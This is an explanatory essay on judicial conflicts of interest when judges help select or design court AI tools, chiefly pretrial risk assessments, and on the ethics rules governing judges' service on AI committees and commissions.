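# Should courts help shape the AI systems they may later judge?

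## How judges come to shape AI systems, and how those systems return to court

Courts in the United States both use artificial intelligence (AI) and decide disputes about it. Judges sit on committees that approve AI software for court staff, on state commissions that advise governments about AI, and on panels that write rules for AI-assisted court filings. Someone who objects to a decision by one of those bodies may later bring a case before the same judges. Suppose a judge helps choose a program that scores arrested people by risk, and a year later a man it rated high risk asks that judge's court to declare it unlawful. This raises the questions of whether the judge should have helped choose the program and who should hear the man's case.

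Something similar happened in New Mexico. In 2014 the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges could not set bail based only on the seriousness of the charge. Late in 2016 the chief judges and court executives of two trial courts in Bernalillo County signed an agreement on behalf of their courts with the Laura and John Arnold Foundation to use its Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime while on release. In July 2017 the Supreme Court changed the bail rules so that a judge could require a secured money bond only after finding that release on other terms would not bring the defendant back to court. Police arrested Darlene Collins on the day the new rules took effect, and she spent almost five days in jail before her first hearing, in one of the two courts that had signed the agreement.

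Collins sued the New Mexico Supreme Court and its justices, both trial courts, and the chief judges and executives who ran those courts. Because she sued in federal court, federal judges decided the case rather than the New Mexico judges she was suing. In *Collins v. Daniels* (2019), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ended the suit on standing (who may sue) and immunity (who may be sued). The court added that New Mexico defendants remain free to assert their constitutional rights in their own criminal cases. If Collins had done that, her objection would have gone first to a court that had agreed to use the tool, and ultimately to the justices who had written the rules.

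### Risk-assessment tools

The Public Safety Assessment is a risk-assessment tool that estimates the chance that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. To build such a tool, researchers study past cases to find which recorded facts, such as age, pending charges and earlier convictions, were associated with missed hearings or new arrests, and they give each fact a weight. Court staff add up the weights for a new defendant, and a separate table or policy, called a decision framework, turns the total into a recommendation such as release or detention. The judge still decides. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) note that most of these tools use older statistical methods and few use machine learning; the weights in the Public Safety Assessment appear to be regression results rounded to whole numbers. People still call these tools AI, and the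 arguments over them began well before chatbots reached the courts.

Risk assessment tools offer the longest record to learn from, partly because of their age. One of the most widely used dates from the 1990s, whereas the first system-wide AI policy in New York's courts took effect in October 2025. Anyone can also validate these tools by comparing their predictions with what happened to the people they scored, such as whether a defendant returned to court. There is no comparable test of whether a legal opinion is correct. A systematic review of six pretrial tools, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi draw on, found a 64 to 73 percent chance that a tool would rank a person who went on to fail above one who did not, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. The same literature suggests that the scores have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly, often because judges override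 them. Findings about accuracy will not carry over to language models, which are very different from a table of weights. Findings about conflicts of interest should carry over better, since a conflict depends on who chose the tool and who reviews it.

### Routes to influence

A judge, or someone chosen by a chief justice, may sit on a council or commission that advises on AI across a whole government. Delaware's chief justice or a designee holds one of 23 votes on such a commission under the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, and the Vermont General Assembly has the chief justice appoint an expert in constitutional and legal rights to a similar council. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Create AI Task Force for US Courts* describes a 2026 proposal in Congress for 15 people to study AI speech technology in the federal courts, with four seats for federal officials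 such as judges, court staff or prosecutors. Such bodies mostly make recommendations, but their advice can reach police, welfare and transport agencies, so a judge who sits on one cannot easily foresee which later cases that advice will affect.

Judges who serve on a court AI committee, which a court system sets up to advise on or approve AI for its own use, are more directly involved in buying a system. They can influence procurement (choosing, contracting for and buying a system) and deployment (putting it to use, including setting rules on who may use it and for what). The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), which supports the federal judiciary, told senators in a letter that its AI task force of judges, court executives and technical and chambers staff had sent every federal court interim guidance on both. Sidney Thomas, an appeals judge, chairs the 24-member task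 force. By September 2026 it had listed more than 60 issues, including probation, pretrial services and the work of public defenders, and made 30 recommendations, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian digest of a Reuters report. The judiciary had not published the guidance itself, so a litigant would have to learn of it from the letter.

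State committees go into more detail. The Vermont Judiciary asked its committee, chaired by an associate justice, to consider what the courts should require of bidders when seeking new technology that includes generative AI. In New York, members of the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence drafted the internal policy that limits judges and staff to approved generative AI programs, according to the committee's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). The court system's technology division chooses the programs, and its initial list included ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot Chat. The committee's judges therefore decided that there should be a list but did not choose what went on it, which would matter a good deal if someone later challenged one of the programs.

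Judges also shape AI by writing court rules, which bind people who had no part in any purchase. New Mexico's bail rules are one example. The New York committee also drafted a model rule for lawyers and parties who use generative AI to prepare court papers. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains that individual judges may adopt the resulting state rule for their own courtrooms. Where they do, anyone who signs a filing vouches for having reviewed the AI's work and may be sanctioned if they did not. The judge who chose the rule then decides whether a lawyer has broken it. At the federal level, the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated opinion evidence for comment in August 2025, though Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are close to shelving their prominent AI rules project.

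Judges have long done work outside their cases. Petkun and Schottenfeld (2025), in *The Judicial Administrative Power*, sort this work by federal judges into rulemaking, managing and communicating. AI work fits all three: a court rule is rulemaking, a software policy is managing, and advice to a governor's commission is communicating. They argue that such work changes a judge's position. In a lawsuit, a judge rules only on the problem the parties bring, but in administration judges pick the problem, gather their own information and settle it for everybody at once. Senator John Shields of Tennessee saw a danger in this in 1922, when Congress was setting up the forerunner of today's Judicial Conference, and wished that judges would "be wholly judges, always judges, and nothing but judges". Congress did not heed him, and more than 2,000 federal judges now help run an administration of over 30,000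 employees.

### How the matter comes back

An AI system probably returns to court most often within a single case. A defendant argues that the judge should ignore a risk score, or that relying on it was unfair, and asks only for a new decision. The judge may have voted for the tool in committee, but approving a tool is a separate judgment from defending a particular use of it. Under New York's policy, the technology division's approval means that a program is technically safe, and any judge may still forbid staff to use it for a particular task. A judge who helped write that policy has therefore not committed to the view that the program suited the task in dispute. Evidence is a harder problem. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, found that the state's rules and guidelines repeatedly call for error rates and independent tests that nobody has produced, and points to at least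 one judge who ran improvised reliability experiments while deciding a dispute. In such a case, a judge who has seen a supplier's demonstration in committee has knowledge that neither party has had a chance to test.

A party can also challenge the policy or the purchase itself. Collins asked for damages, a declaration that the bail rules and the use of the tool were unconstitutional, and an order to stop both. A company that lost a contract could bring a similar suit over the procurement. In these suits, the people who adopted the tool become defendants or witnesses, but the New Mexico case suggests that courts may seldom get as far as examining the tool. State courts, and officials sued in their official roles, had sovereign immunity. The justices had legislative immunity, because a court that writes general rules is doing legislative work. Collins could no longer seek an order about future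 conduct because the state had dropped its case against her. Her lawyers had argued in the trial court that signing up for the assessment was an administrative act, which judicial immunity does not cover, but they did not press the point on appeal and the Tenth Circuit treated it as abandoned. The case therefore left open whether a chief judge who signs for an AI tool acts as a judge or as a manager. The trial court also sanctioned the lawyers at the defendants' request, and the appeals court upheld the sanctions, which is likely to discourage similar suits.

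If courts dismiss suits like this before reaching the merits, people have to raise their objections in ordinary state court cases, where the judges belong to the system that adopted the tool.

The supplier may also be sued. A New Jersey court released a man under a system that uses the Arnold Foundation's assessment, and days later he allegedly killed June Rodgers's son. Rodgers sued the foundation. The Third Circuit's *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020) upheld the dismissal of her claim because the assessment, a formula that is not distributed commercially, is not a "product" under the state's product-liability law. The ruling does not bind later courts. In another case, a lawyer sued OpenAI and court officials over her referral for discipline, which followed a brief with AI-generated errors. A judge in New York dismissed the suit in July 2026, as Mealey's reported in *OpenAI,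 Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026). The court officials were immune, and the judge declined to take up the state-law product claims against OpenAI. Plaintiffs can generally take such claims to state court, and New York's state court system included OpenAI's ChatGPT on its first list of approved AI tools.

AI suppliers also appear in cases that have nothing to do with any court's software. Authors are suing Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies over copyright, and the federal judge Trina Thompson withdrew from one such suit, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge recuses in authors' copyright suit against AI companies*. She gave no reason, so her withdrawal is not evidence of a conflict over procurement, but it does show how common it is for AI companies to appear before judges.

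### Who holds the seat

A judicial appointee may be a judge, or a non-judge whom a chief justice or court has chosen to sit on a body outside ordinary casework. The risk varies with who is appointed.

A sitting judge who helps shape an AI system faces the most direct conflict, because a clerk may soon assign that judge a case about it. The remedy is recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict or the appearance of one. Recusal leaves the court without that judge for the case, and the problem grows with the number of tools the judge has helped to approve.

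Retired judges mostly avoid the problem of ruling on AI systems they helped shape. Nathan Hecht, a former chief justice of Texas, chairs a Council on Criminal Justice task force that plans to issue guidance on buying AI for courts, police and prisons, according to Route Fifty's *AI task force to help guide the tech's use in criminal justice*. Unless a court calls him back to hear cases, he will not rule on what the task force recommends. His standing with former colleagues may still lead them to give his guidance more weight than a stranger's.

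Court administrators don't decide cases, so they have nothing to recuse from. But they often buy the AI systems, as court executives did in New Mexico alongside their chief judges, and they work for the judges who may have to review the contract. A judge who reviews it is ruling on the conduct of a close subordinate, and may have approved that conduct earlier.

Outside experts are linked to the court by their appointment, but a chief justice who names a law professor to a commission has not endorsed whatever the professor later recommends. How separate the expert is from the court depends on the terms of the appointment. New York's committee members, who include practising lawyers and academics, serve at the pleasure of the Chief Administrative Judge, whose power to remove them ties them to the court more closely than a fixed term would. Practising lawyers raise a further problem, since they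 may later represent clients before judges they served with on the committee.

### Personal and institutional conflict

A judge has a personal conflict if they drafted the policy, voted for the tool, met the supplier or defended the choice in public. Another judge can then take the case. The conflict is institutional if the court itself helped, and reassigning the case within that court helps much less. The new judge works under the same policy, may use the tool every day, and may depend on the chief judge who approved it. A judge who joined the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Court in 2020, for example, would have had only an institutional conflict over an agreement the court made in 2016. At New Mexico's Supreme Court, the justices had both kinds of conflict, since Collins named five justices as defendants over rules that the court had adopted, and no colleague without a conflict was left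 to take the case.

Petkun and Schottenfeld consider the institutional problem serious enough to propose that Congress move some of the federal judiciary's administrative duties to new independent agencies. But courts have always written their own procedural rules and then heard arguments about them, and few people think every such ruling is tainted. If writing a rule disqualified a whole court, a state's highest court could hardly hear a dispute over its own procedures. This objection is persuasive for general rules, which apply to everyone and which a court can amend when a case exposes a fault. It is weaker for a contract with one supplier, where the court has a budget, a working relationship and perhaps its reputation at stake. Keeping judges off every committee would not remove the problem either, because a court that uses software still needs an employee to choose it.

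## Which choices in an AI tool call for a judge

Judges are more useful for some choices in an AI tool than for others. With a risk-assessment tool, someone has to decide on the outcome to predict, the data, the permitted inputs, the cut-off scores, the decision framework, the rule for overriding a recommendation, the validation, and what the parties may see. Some of these choices are legal, some are statistical, and several are both.

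### The outcome, the data and the inputs

Choosing which outcome a tool predicts is partly a technical matter and partly one for a judge. Eaglin's *Constructing Recidivism Risk* (2017) found that most developers of sentencing tools define reoffending as a new arrest. Arrest records are cheap and quick to collect. The team behind Ohio's tools also gathered data on convictions but settled on arrests, largely because following cases to the end would have taken longer. But an arrest does not prove a crime, and police arrest Black people for drug offences at disproportionate rates although drug use is similar across races. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi have more confidence in tests that use missed hearings as the outcome, because those records depend less on how many police officers patrol a district.

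A judge contributes knowledge of what the hearing is for. If state law lets a court set bail only to make sure the defendant returns to court, a score that combines missed hearings with new arrests is of little use. Judges can supply this knowledge without designing the tool. Ohio's developers, for example, built a separate tool for misdemeanours after judges asked for finer distinctions.

The choice of data is mainly technical. One of the Ohio tools was built from a sample of 681 adults. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission had records on more than 41,000 people, but they came from only four of the state's 67 counties. Developers also have to decide what to do with impossible records, such as Eaglin's example of a 27-year-old who has supposedly just finished a 100-year sentence. Judges have little to say about sample sizes, but they can explain a gap in the records. When a judge keeps a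 defendant in jail, nobody can observe whether that person would have offended on release, and judges often detain people for reasons the database doesn't record.

Which inputs a tool may use is mainly a legal question. According to Eaglin, Indiana and North Carolina bar courts from considering acquittals at sentencing, and Minnesota and Washington exclude offences that did not end in a conviction. Yet Indiana and Minnesota have allowed tools that count arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. A judge who read the list of inputs would probably notice the conflict, but a validation study would not reveal it, since counting arrests may well improve the predictions.

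Whether a tool should account for gender is a harder question. Wisconsin does not allow gender as a sentencing factor, but a tool that treats women like men may overstate the risk that women pose. A judge can say what the law allows, and a statistician can estimate how much the rule reduces the tool's accuracy.

People other than judges also catch such problems. Pennsylvania's commission planned to count a defendant's county of origin and dropped it after public criticism, although its own researchers had recommended keeping it.

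### Cut-off scores

A cut-off score is the point at which a number becomes a label such as "high risk". This choice is also mixed, because statistics describe the consequences of each cut-off but people have to decide which consequences they prefer. For example, suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants and releases them all. 650 defendants score 3 or below, and the other 350 divide as follows.

| Score | Defendants | Rearrests | No rearrest |
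|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 40 (20%) | 160 |
| 5 | 100 | 30 (30%) | 70 |
| 6 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 30 |

If the court flags people who score 5 or 6, it flags 150 people, and police rearrest 50 of them. If it also flags people who score 4, it flags 350, and police rearrest 90. Lowering the cut-off adds 40 people whom police rearrest and 160 whom they don't, a ratio of one to four.

No statistic shows which policy is right. The area under the curve (AUC), the usual measure of how well a tool ranks people, covers every possible cut-off, so it is the same for both policies. Calibration, which compares predicted rates with actual ones, is also the same, because police rearrest 20 percent of those who score 4 wherever the court draws the line.

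Accuracy, the share of predictions that turn out right, does change, but it is highest when the tool flags nobody. Even at score 6, police rearrest only 40 percent of the group, so any flag is more likely to be wrong than right. This is because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed rearrest and a needless flag, which few people would accept.

The cut-off therefore depends on how a court weighs needless flags against missed rearrests. Let *r* be the number of needless flags it would accept to catch one rearrest, and *p* the share of people at a given score whom police rearrest. Flagging that score is worthwhile if *r* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 1.5 at score 6, about 2.3 at score 5, and 4 at score 4. A court that would accept three needless flags should flag scores of 5 and above, and a court that would accept five should also flag score 4. The cut-off also depends on what a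 flag leads to, because a needless week in jail can lose someone a job, while a needless text-message reminder does almost no harm.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. Eaglin argues that government agencies should always set the threshold and that developers should not offer default cut-offs. The maker of COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk tool, does offer them. Virginia's legislature told its sentencing commission that it wanted the state's risk tool to recommend the lowest-risk 25 percent of certain offenders for alternatives to prison.

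Judges have no special authority over how to weigh needless detention against crime that detention would have prevented. They disagree about it themselves, since a strict judge is partly one who accepts more needless detention to prevent more crime. Two or three judges on a committee would set one view for all their colleagues. A legislature is better placed to settle the question, if it is willing to. Judges can still say what the law requires before a court may detain anyone, which limits the cut-offs the court may choose.

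### From the score to the decision

Writing the decision framework is mainly legal work. The people who write it decide whether "high risk" means weekly phone calls, an ankle monitor or a detention hearing, so they need to know which of these the law permits for which charges. A court can revise the framework without changing the scores, as New Jersey has done. Judges also know what help is available locally. In *Judging Risk*, Garrett and Monahan (2020) surveyed judges in Virginia, and a strong majority reported that their jurisdictions lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Good predictions can't make up for a framework that recommends treatment where no treatment places exist.

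The override rule, which governs when and how a judge may depart from the recommendation, is a mixed case. The law sets how much discretion a judge must keep, but procedure affects how freely judges use it. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, point out that having to explain each departure on the record takes judges more time and makes them easier to blame when someone they released commits a crime. Working judges can probably foresee that pressure better than a supplier can.

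Judges may have trouble telling which of their overrides help. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they responded to useful facts such as violent charges. Judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, even though such addresses predicted little. A court writing an override rule therefore needs records of past overrides as well as its judges' opinions.

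Validation is mainly technical, and a judge contributes mostly by insisting on it. Wisconsin had received a report stressing the need to test COMPAS on its own population, but it had not done so when a court considered a COMPAS score in sentencing Eric Loomis. One part of validation does require a choice about values. When groups have different rearrest rates, no tool can satisfy every measure of fairness at once, so somebody has to choose which measure matters most. This problem is behind the dispute over COMPAS and race.

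Disclosure to the parties is mainly a legal question, and judges can contribute a lot to it. A defence lawyer can hardly contest a score without knowing the inputs, their weights and the test results, and suppliers often treat some of these as trade secrets. Courts have not been forthcoming either. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which researchers used public-records laws to ask sixteen courts about a risk-assessment tool. Only one supplied any information, and most claimed to be exempt.

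Eaglin recommends that courts demand disclosure before adopting a tool, while they can still refuse it. A judge who has handled disputes over evidence will know what to ask for. But a judge who accepts a secrecy clause may later have to rule on a defendant's request to see what the clause covers.

### Whether the tool helps

A tool can have lawful inputs and a sensible cut-off and still do no good. In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions: whether the tool predicts, whether it beats judges, and whether judges decide better with it. They compare these questions to the stages of a drug trial, which begins with a basic safety test, then compares the drug with current treatment, and then tests its effect on patients on a large scale. A tool that passes one stage may still fail the next.

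On the first question, the tools do predict, though modestly. On the same ranking measure, AUC, sentencing tools vary more than the pretrial tools described earlier, scoring from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

The evidence on the second question is mixed. In one well-known study, researchers trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and estimated through simulation that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. The judges in those cases had released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48 percent risk. However, that model was a research exercise. A study of the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the New Mexico case, found that its recommendations produced more errors than judges deciding alone.

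The third question matters most to a court, and the best evidence on it comes from the first randomised field trial of a risk-assessment tool, which had a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but their rates of error about reoffending did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Although the trial tested only one tool in one setting, it suggests that a court should not assume a tool helps just because it predicts well.

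Suppliers can often produce evidence on the first question. Only courts can produce good evidence on the third, because that requires a trial in which judges decide some cases with the tool and some without it. Agreeing to this trial before adopting a tool may be the most useful thing a court's judges can do.

### The case for involving judges

The main argument for involving judges is that developers are already making decisions about law and policy without them. Eaglin looked for evidence that developers had consulted state rules on which facts may count at sentencing and found none in the material she reviewed. Developers want cheap, plentiful data, and that preference can conflict with a state's sentencing policy.

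The law professor Anupam Chander has argued that algorithms are less likely than human decision-makers to encode unconscious bias, because programmers must write their instructions down. Eaglin replies that developers are human decision-makers too, and that the public usually cannot review their internal explanations. Her reply is convincing about choices such as using arrest records, because writing down the instruction to use them does not correct them.

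Eaglin's argument supports outside scrutiny more than it supports judges in particular. She wants public hearings, comment periods and legislation as well as advice from criminal-justice experts, only some of whom would be judges. In a later paper, *Technologically Distorted Conceptions of Punishment* (2019), she argues that risk tools also change how society talks about punishment and push race, class and power out of the debate. If she is right, a judge who corrects one input leaves the larger problem in place and may make the tool look more respectable.

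A stronger reason to involve judges specifically is that they could catch problems early. Loomis's challenge reached Wisconsin's highest court, and Mulligan and Bamberger note that the courts never established how COMPAS used gender. By then the state had used the tool in thousands of cases, and the evidence suggests the state had left the decision about gender to the supplier. A judge who asked about gender before the purchase could have held up the contract until somebody answered.

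Judges are also independent of the executive and of suppliers. In some states the corrections department in effect chooses the sentencing tool, because courts use whatever is already in place. Ohio law gives the department that choice outright. A judge has less reason than a corrections department to favour a tool that suits prison administration, and no reason to favour a particular company. Judges are less independent when the court itself is buying the tool and wants the purchase to succeed.

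Mulligan and Bamberger describe the wider problem as agencies treating policy decisions as purchases. Procurement rules exist to secure good prices and fair bidding, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge the result. The people the software affects have no say. Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies consult experts, give reasons and invite public comment, as they would for other policies.

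One reply is that governments could improve procurement instead of replacing it. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes purchasing as a neglected way to regulate and criticises rules that favoured the lowest bidder. Neither approach will catch everything, because some AI proposals may bypass the usual bidding process, as Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* warns. That could happen when a supplier adds an AI feature to software that a court already uses.

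The federal Administrative Procedure Act, the main source of the procedures Mulligan and Bamberger have in mind, does not apply to the federal courts. A court that buys its own tool would have to adopt similar procedures voluntarily. Having a judge on the committee does not replace asking the public for its views.

### The case against

The first objection is that people become attached to what they have made. Experiments have found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits an existing belief, among jurors and professional judges. Those experiments did not involve tools that the judges had helped design, but it is reasonable to infer that the bias would apply there too. A judge who spent a year negotiating a decision framework has already heard the arguments for it and may find a defendant's objections familiar and unpersuasive.

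A second objection is that judges have weak technical knowledge. In Loomis's case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required warnings alongside COMPAS scores, including one about the lack of local validation. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges have the expertise to understand what such warnings mean in practice. Experiments have also found that judges neglect base rates, meaning how common an event is. A judge who makes that mistake could hear "high risk" and assume that rearrest is likely, even though most people with the highest score in the invented example are not rearrested. Statisticians on a committee can correct such errors if the judges listen to them rather than to the supplier's sales staff.

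Designing a tool can take years, and judges may have little time to take part. Pennsylvania's commission issued its first interim report in 2011 and was still publishing proposals for comment in 2017. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges in large urban courts whose caseloads are often unmanageable and who make pretrial decisions with too little time and information. Such judges may attend only a few committee meetings, which would give the tool judicial approval without much judicial scrutiny.

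Finally, litigants who learn that the judge helped choose the tool have reason to doubt that they will get a fair hearing, even if the judge is open-minded. Keeping judges out of the design would reduce this doubt but not end it. The Justice Speakers Institute, a judicial training consultancy, argues that a court endorses an automated tool's structure whenever it relies on the resulting record.

These objections are strongest for the choices where judges are most useful. Defendants will seldom challenge how a developer cleaned the data, but they will object to an unlawful input, a rule that discourages overrides, or a refusal to disclose the weights. Judges could avoid much of the difficulty by stating the legal requirements in writing before any purchase and letting others choose the weights and supplier and handle the validation. A judge who has written that state law excludes acquittals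 has taken a position on the law, as judges do in their opinions. But if the same judge also voted to buy the product, a later challenge would put that judge's own decision in question.

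## When a judge may accept a seat on an AI body under judicial ethics codes

Judicial ethics codes, which govern judges' conduct on and off the bench, already cover service on government committees, so a judge invited to join an AI body can start with those rules. The judge should decline if the body's work doesn't concern the law, the legal system or the administration of justice. Even if it does, the judge has to consider whether serving would cast reasonable doubt on their impartiality or lead to frequent recusal.

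Most of the guidance on applying these tests comes from ethics opinions, in which a committee advises a judge on stated facts. In most states these opinions do not bind the body that disciplines judges, though a judge who followed one can cite it as evidence of good faith. *Ethics and Judges' Evolving Roles Off the Bench* (Gray, 2002) surveyed dozens of them, mostly about commissions on domestic violence, child abuse and drugs. Gray gives little weight to opinions that approve a commission's subject without addressing impartiality.

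### What the codes require

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes a Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which binds nobody until a state adopts it. By 2002 every state but Montana had based its own code on a version of the model. Three rules in the ABA's 2007 rewrite affect whether a judge may accept a seat on an AI body.

Under Rule 3.4, in the wording that Arizona Courts use, a judge may not accept a seat on a governmental committee, board or commission unless it "concerns the law, the legal system, or the administration of justice". Even when the body qualifies, judges should weigh the subject, the time involved and the independence of the judiciary, according to an official comment. Rule 3.1 applies to outside work of every kind and bars anything that would interfere with judicial duties, lead to frequent disqualification, or appear to a reasonable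 person to undermine the judge's independence, integrity or impartiality. Under Rule 3.2, a judge may not volunteer to testify before legislators or consult with executive officials, except on the law and the legal system, on matters the judge learned about through judicial work, or on the judge's own behalf.

Federal judges have a separate code in the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*. Its Canon 4 rules out activities that detract from the dignity of the office, interfere with official duties, reflect adversely on impartiality or lead to frequent disqualification. Under Canon 4F, a judge may accept a government appointment only if it concerns the law, the legal system or the administration of justice, or if a federal statute requires a judge to fill it. Even then, the judge should refuse if the work would tend to undermine public confidence in the courts.

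States have changed the template. The *Indiana Code of Judicial Conduct* lets a judge join a body outside the permitted subjects with the state Supreme Court's prior approval. Indiana judges can therefore seek approval to join a broad AI commission, an option Arizona judges lack.

A legislature may also reserve a seat for a judge, and ethics committees disagree about whether the judge may then accept it. In Gray's survey, Washington's committee told a judge not to join a public health and safety network, even though the statute named judges as members, because legislators cannot override the judicial code. Committees in Alabama and Florida deferred to the legislature in similar cases. Gray agrees with Washington's committee because legislators may create such a seat without considering how it affects a judge's impartiality. That seems especially likely with AI commissions, whose sponsors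 may only want every branch of government represented.

### Whether the work concerns the law

The fullest explanation of the permitted subjects is Advisory Opinion 93, dated June 2009, in the U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*. In it, the federal judiciary's Committee on Codes of Conduct notes that many organisations use law as a tool to pursue their own aims. A judge may help to improve the legal system or the law "qua law", meaning as law, but may not join a project that merely uses the law to reach a social, political or civic goal. The committee therefore advised against joining a group that lobbied for a particular policy on drug and alcohol abuse, but it approved of groups that promoted arbitration or worked to end gender bias in the judiciary.

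The committee uses two tests to decide whether a judge may accept a seat. The first is whether the body wants the judge for their judicial experience. A judge who had been a state senator could not join a Senate ethics panel, because the panel mainly wanted a former senator. The second is whether the work serves people who use the legal system generally, or the system itself, rather than one constituency. In borderline cases, the committee asks how closely the work relates to the courts' core mission of "delivering unbiased, effective justice to all".

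Suppose a governor sets up an AI body whose charter covers traffic cameras, software that detects welfare fraud, school software and bail tools. A judge has special knowledge of bail hearings, and a fair bail process benefits everyone who comes to court, so the bail part of the charter passes both tests. Traffic cameras and school software fail both. Welfare-fraud software is harder to classify because a judge knows a good deal about how a claimant should be able to contest an automated accusation but nothing special about how to detect fraud.

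Some state committees apply a stricter test. In 1998 the Massachusetts committee told a judge not to join a city commission on community policing, because the commission dealt with how the police work and had no direct connection with how the courts work. The committee noted that almost every social problem eventually reaches a courtroom. Gray adds that if this were enough to qualify a commission, the exception for legal subjects would leave almost nothing of the rule. AI raises the same problem, since an agency that makes decisions with software can expect some of them to end in litigation. On the Massachusetts reasoning, a judge could not join a body on police use of facial recognition, even if the resulting evidence often came to court.

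Utah's committee considered a state anti-discrimination council and decided that a concern with justice "in a broader sense" was not enough for a judge to join, though a judge could have joined a commission on access to the courts for victims of discrimination. By that standard, a commitment to ethical AI would not be enough to let a judge join a government AI body.

Court AI committees raise far fewer difficulties. When a chief justice assigns a judge to one, the judge is arguably doing court work rather than outside work, and in any case the federal committee lists the administration of the courts' business among its clearest examples of permitted subjects. Bodies that work across several institutions can also qualify. In 2021 a committee appointed by California's Supreme Court approved service on the state's Access to Justice Commission and on its Child Welfare Council, which coordinates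 courts and other agencies. California Courts' *Ethics Committee Issues Advice About Judicial Membership in Law-Related Organizations* (2021) reports that the committee warned judges to stay out of broader policy and political matters.

Federal judges face a further limit because of the independence of the federal courts. The federal committee has advised them not to join state bodies with quasi-legislative duties, even to improve state law. It also told a judge not to sit on a state supreme court's commission on racial and ethnic bias, because federal courts sometimes have to consider that court's decisions. A federal judge should therefore probably refuse a seat on a state court's AI committee, although the subject is clearly suitable.

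### Serving on one subcommittee

Most charters for government AI bodies are likely to mix suitable and unsuitable subjects, so a judge may want to join only for the court-related part. Several judicial ethics committees have allowed this. South Carolina's told a judge not to join a state task force on children's justice, but said the judge could join its subcommittee on delays in child protection hearings and coordination between courts. The judge had to know before accepting that the work would be limited to those subjects. Alaska's committee allowed judges onto a similar task force without a formal subcommittee, provided they kept out of its work on investigation and prosecution. Gray suggests a judge could leave the room when broader topics come up, and should remind other members of the limits on the judge's role.

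Massachusetts's committee disagreed, advising that judges may not join a commission with any business outside the permitted subjects, even if part of its work qualifies. Virginia's committee thought a judge on the state crime commission, which investigated crimes as well as studying them, would find it extremely difficult to keep to the permitted work.

There is a strong case for limited service on a government AI body, because a subcommittee can handle bail tools without ever discussing traffic cameras. But the full commission will publish its recommendations under all its members' names, and few readers will know which ones the judge had no part in. In 1997, a California committee raised a related objection about advocacy groups, that the public would connect the judge with the advocacy whatever the judge's actual role. If the subcommittee publishes its own report, and the judge's name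 appears only on that, most of this objection no longer applies.

### Impartiality and the eight California factors

The California Judges Association's *Serving on Governmental Task Force* (2022), also known as Opinion 80, sets out eight questions that its ethics committee drew from its earlier informal advice to judges:

1. Does the issue relate to a core mission of the court?
2. Does the task force deal with issues that matter to only one side of a controversy?
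3. Will the judge become involved in matters, as opposed to issues, that will come before the judge's court?
4. Do all the stakeholders have a representative?
5. Will the work include lobbying on subjects not directly related to improving the law or the legal system?
6. Will the work involve the court in controversy?
7. Who created the task force?
8. Do judges normally know this issue well because of their position?

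The committee doesn't say how much weight each question carries, but it evidently doesn't treat the one about controversy as decisive, since it approved seats on task forces on gangs and domestic violence. A strict reading of that question would keep judges off almost every AI body, because people disagree about the use of AI in policing, welfare and employment. In the committee's examples, the answer depends mostly on who else is a member and how close the work comes to actual cases.

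### Issues and matters

A judge may hold views on an issue, which is a general subject such as whether judges should use risk scores at bail hearings. Judges do this whenever they write an opinion on a statute and then hear the next case under it. A matter is a particular dispute, such as one defendant's challenge to the score that kept him in jail. A judge who forms a view of a matter outside court has decided something before hearing the arguments the parties are entitled to make.

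Courts have mostly accepted this distinction. Gray describes a federal judge who served on the attorney general's commission on pornography and later presided over the trial of a man for sex with a girl under 16. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to overturn the conviction because the link between the commission's work and the trial was too weak. Idaho's Supreme Court ruled similarly on a judge who served on a governor's task force for children at risk, noting that the task force had no agenda on how to punish convicted abusers. The case closest to AI policy-making comes from the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, which held that a judge who chaired the commission that wrote the federal sentencing guidelines could hear cases about them.

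These rulings don't quite settle whether a judge should accept a seat. The court in the pornography case had reason to be cautious, because recusal would have meant undoing a conviction. An ethics committee that advises a judge before an appointment can recommend refusal without causing much disruption.

A judge on an AI body who recommends that every agency test its software is dealing with an issue. If the body investigates one agency's system for mistakenly cutting off people's benefits, the judge is very close to a matter, because those people may sue. Ethics committees have been similarly cautious about judges reviewing deaths from domestic violence or child abuse. West Virginia's committee advised a judge not to join a team that reviewed domestic violence killings, even after the cases had closed, because similar cases would follow. Alabama's committee allowed a judge to help plan such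 a team but not to serve on it, according to NCJFCJ's *extra-judicial activity and judicial leadership* (2019), a digest from an association of juvenile and family court judges.

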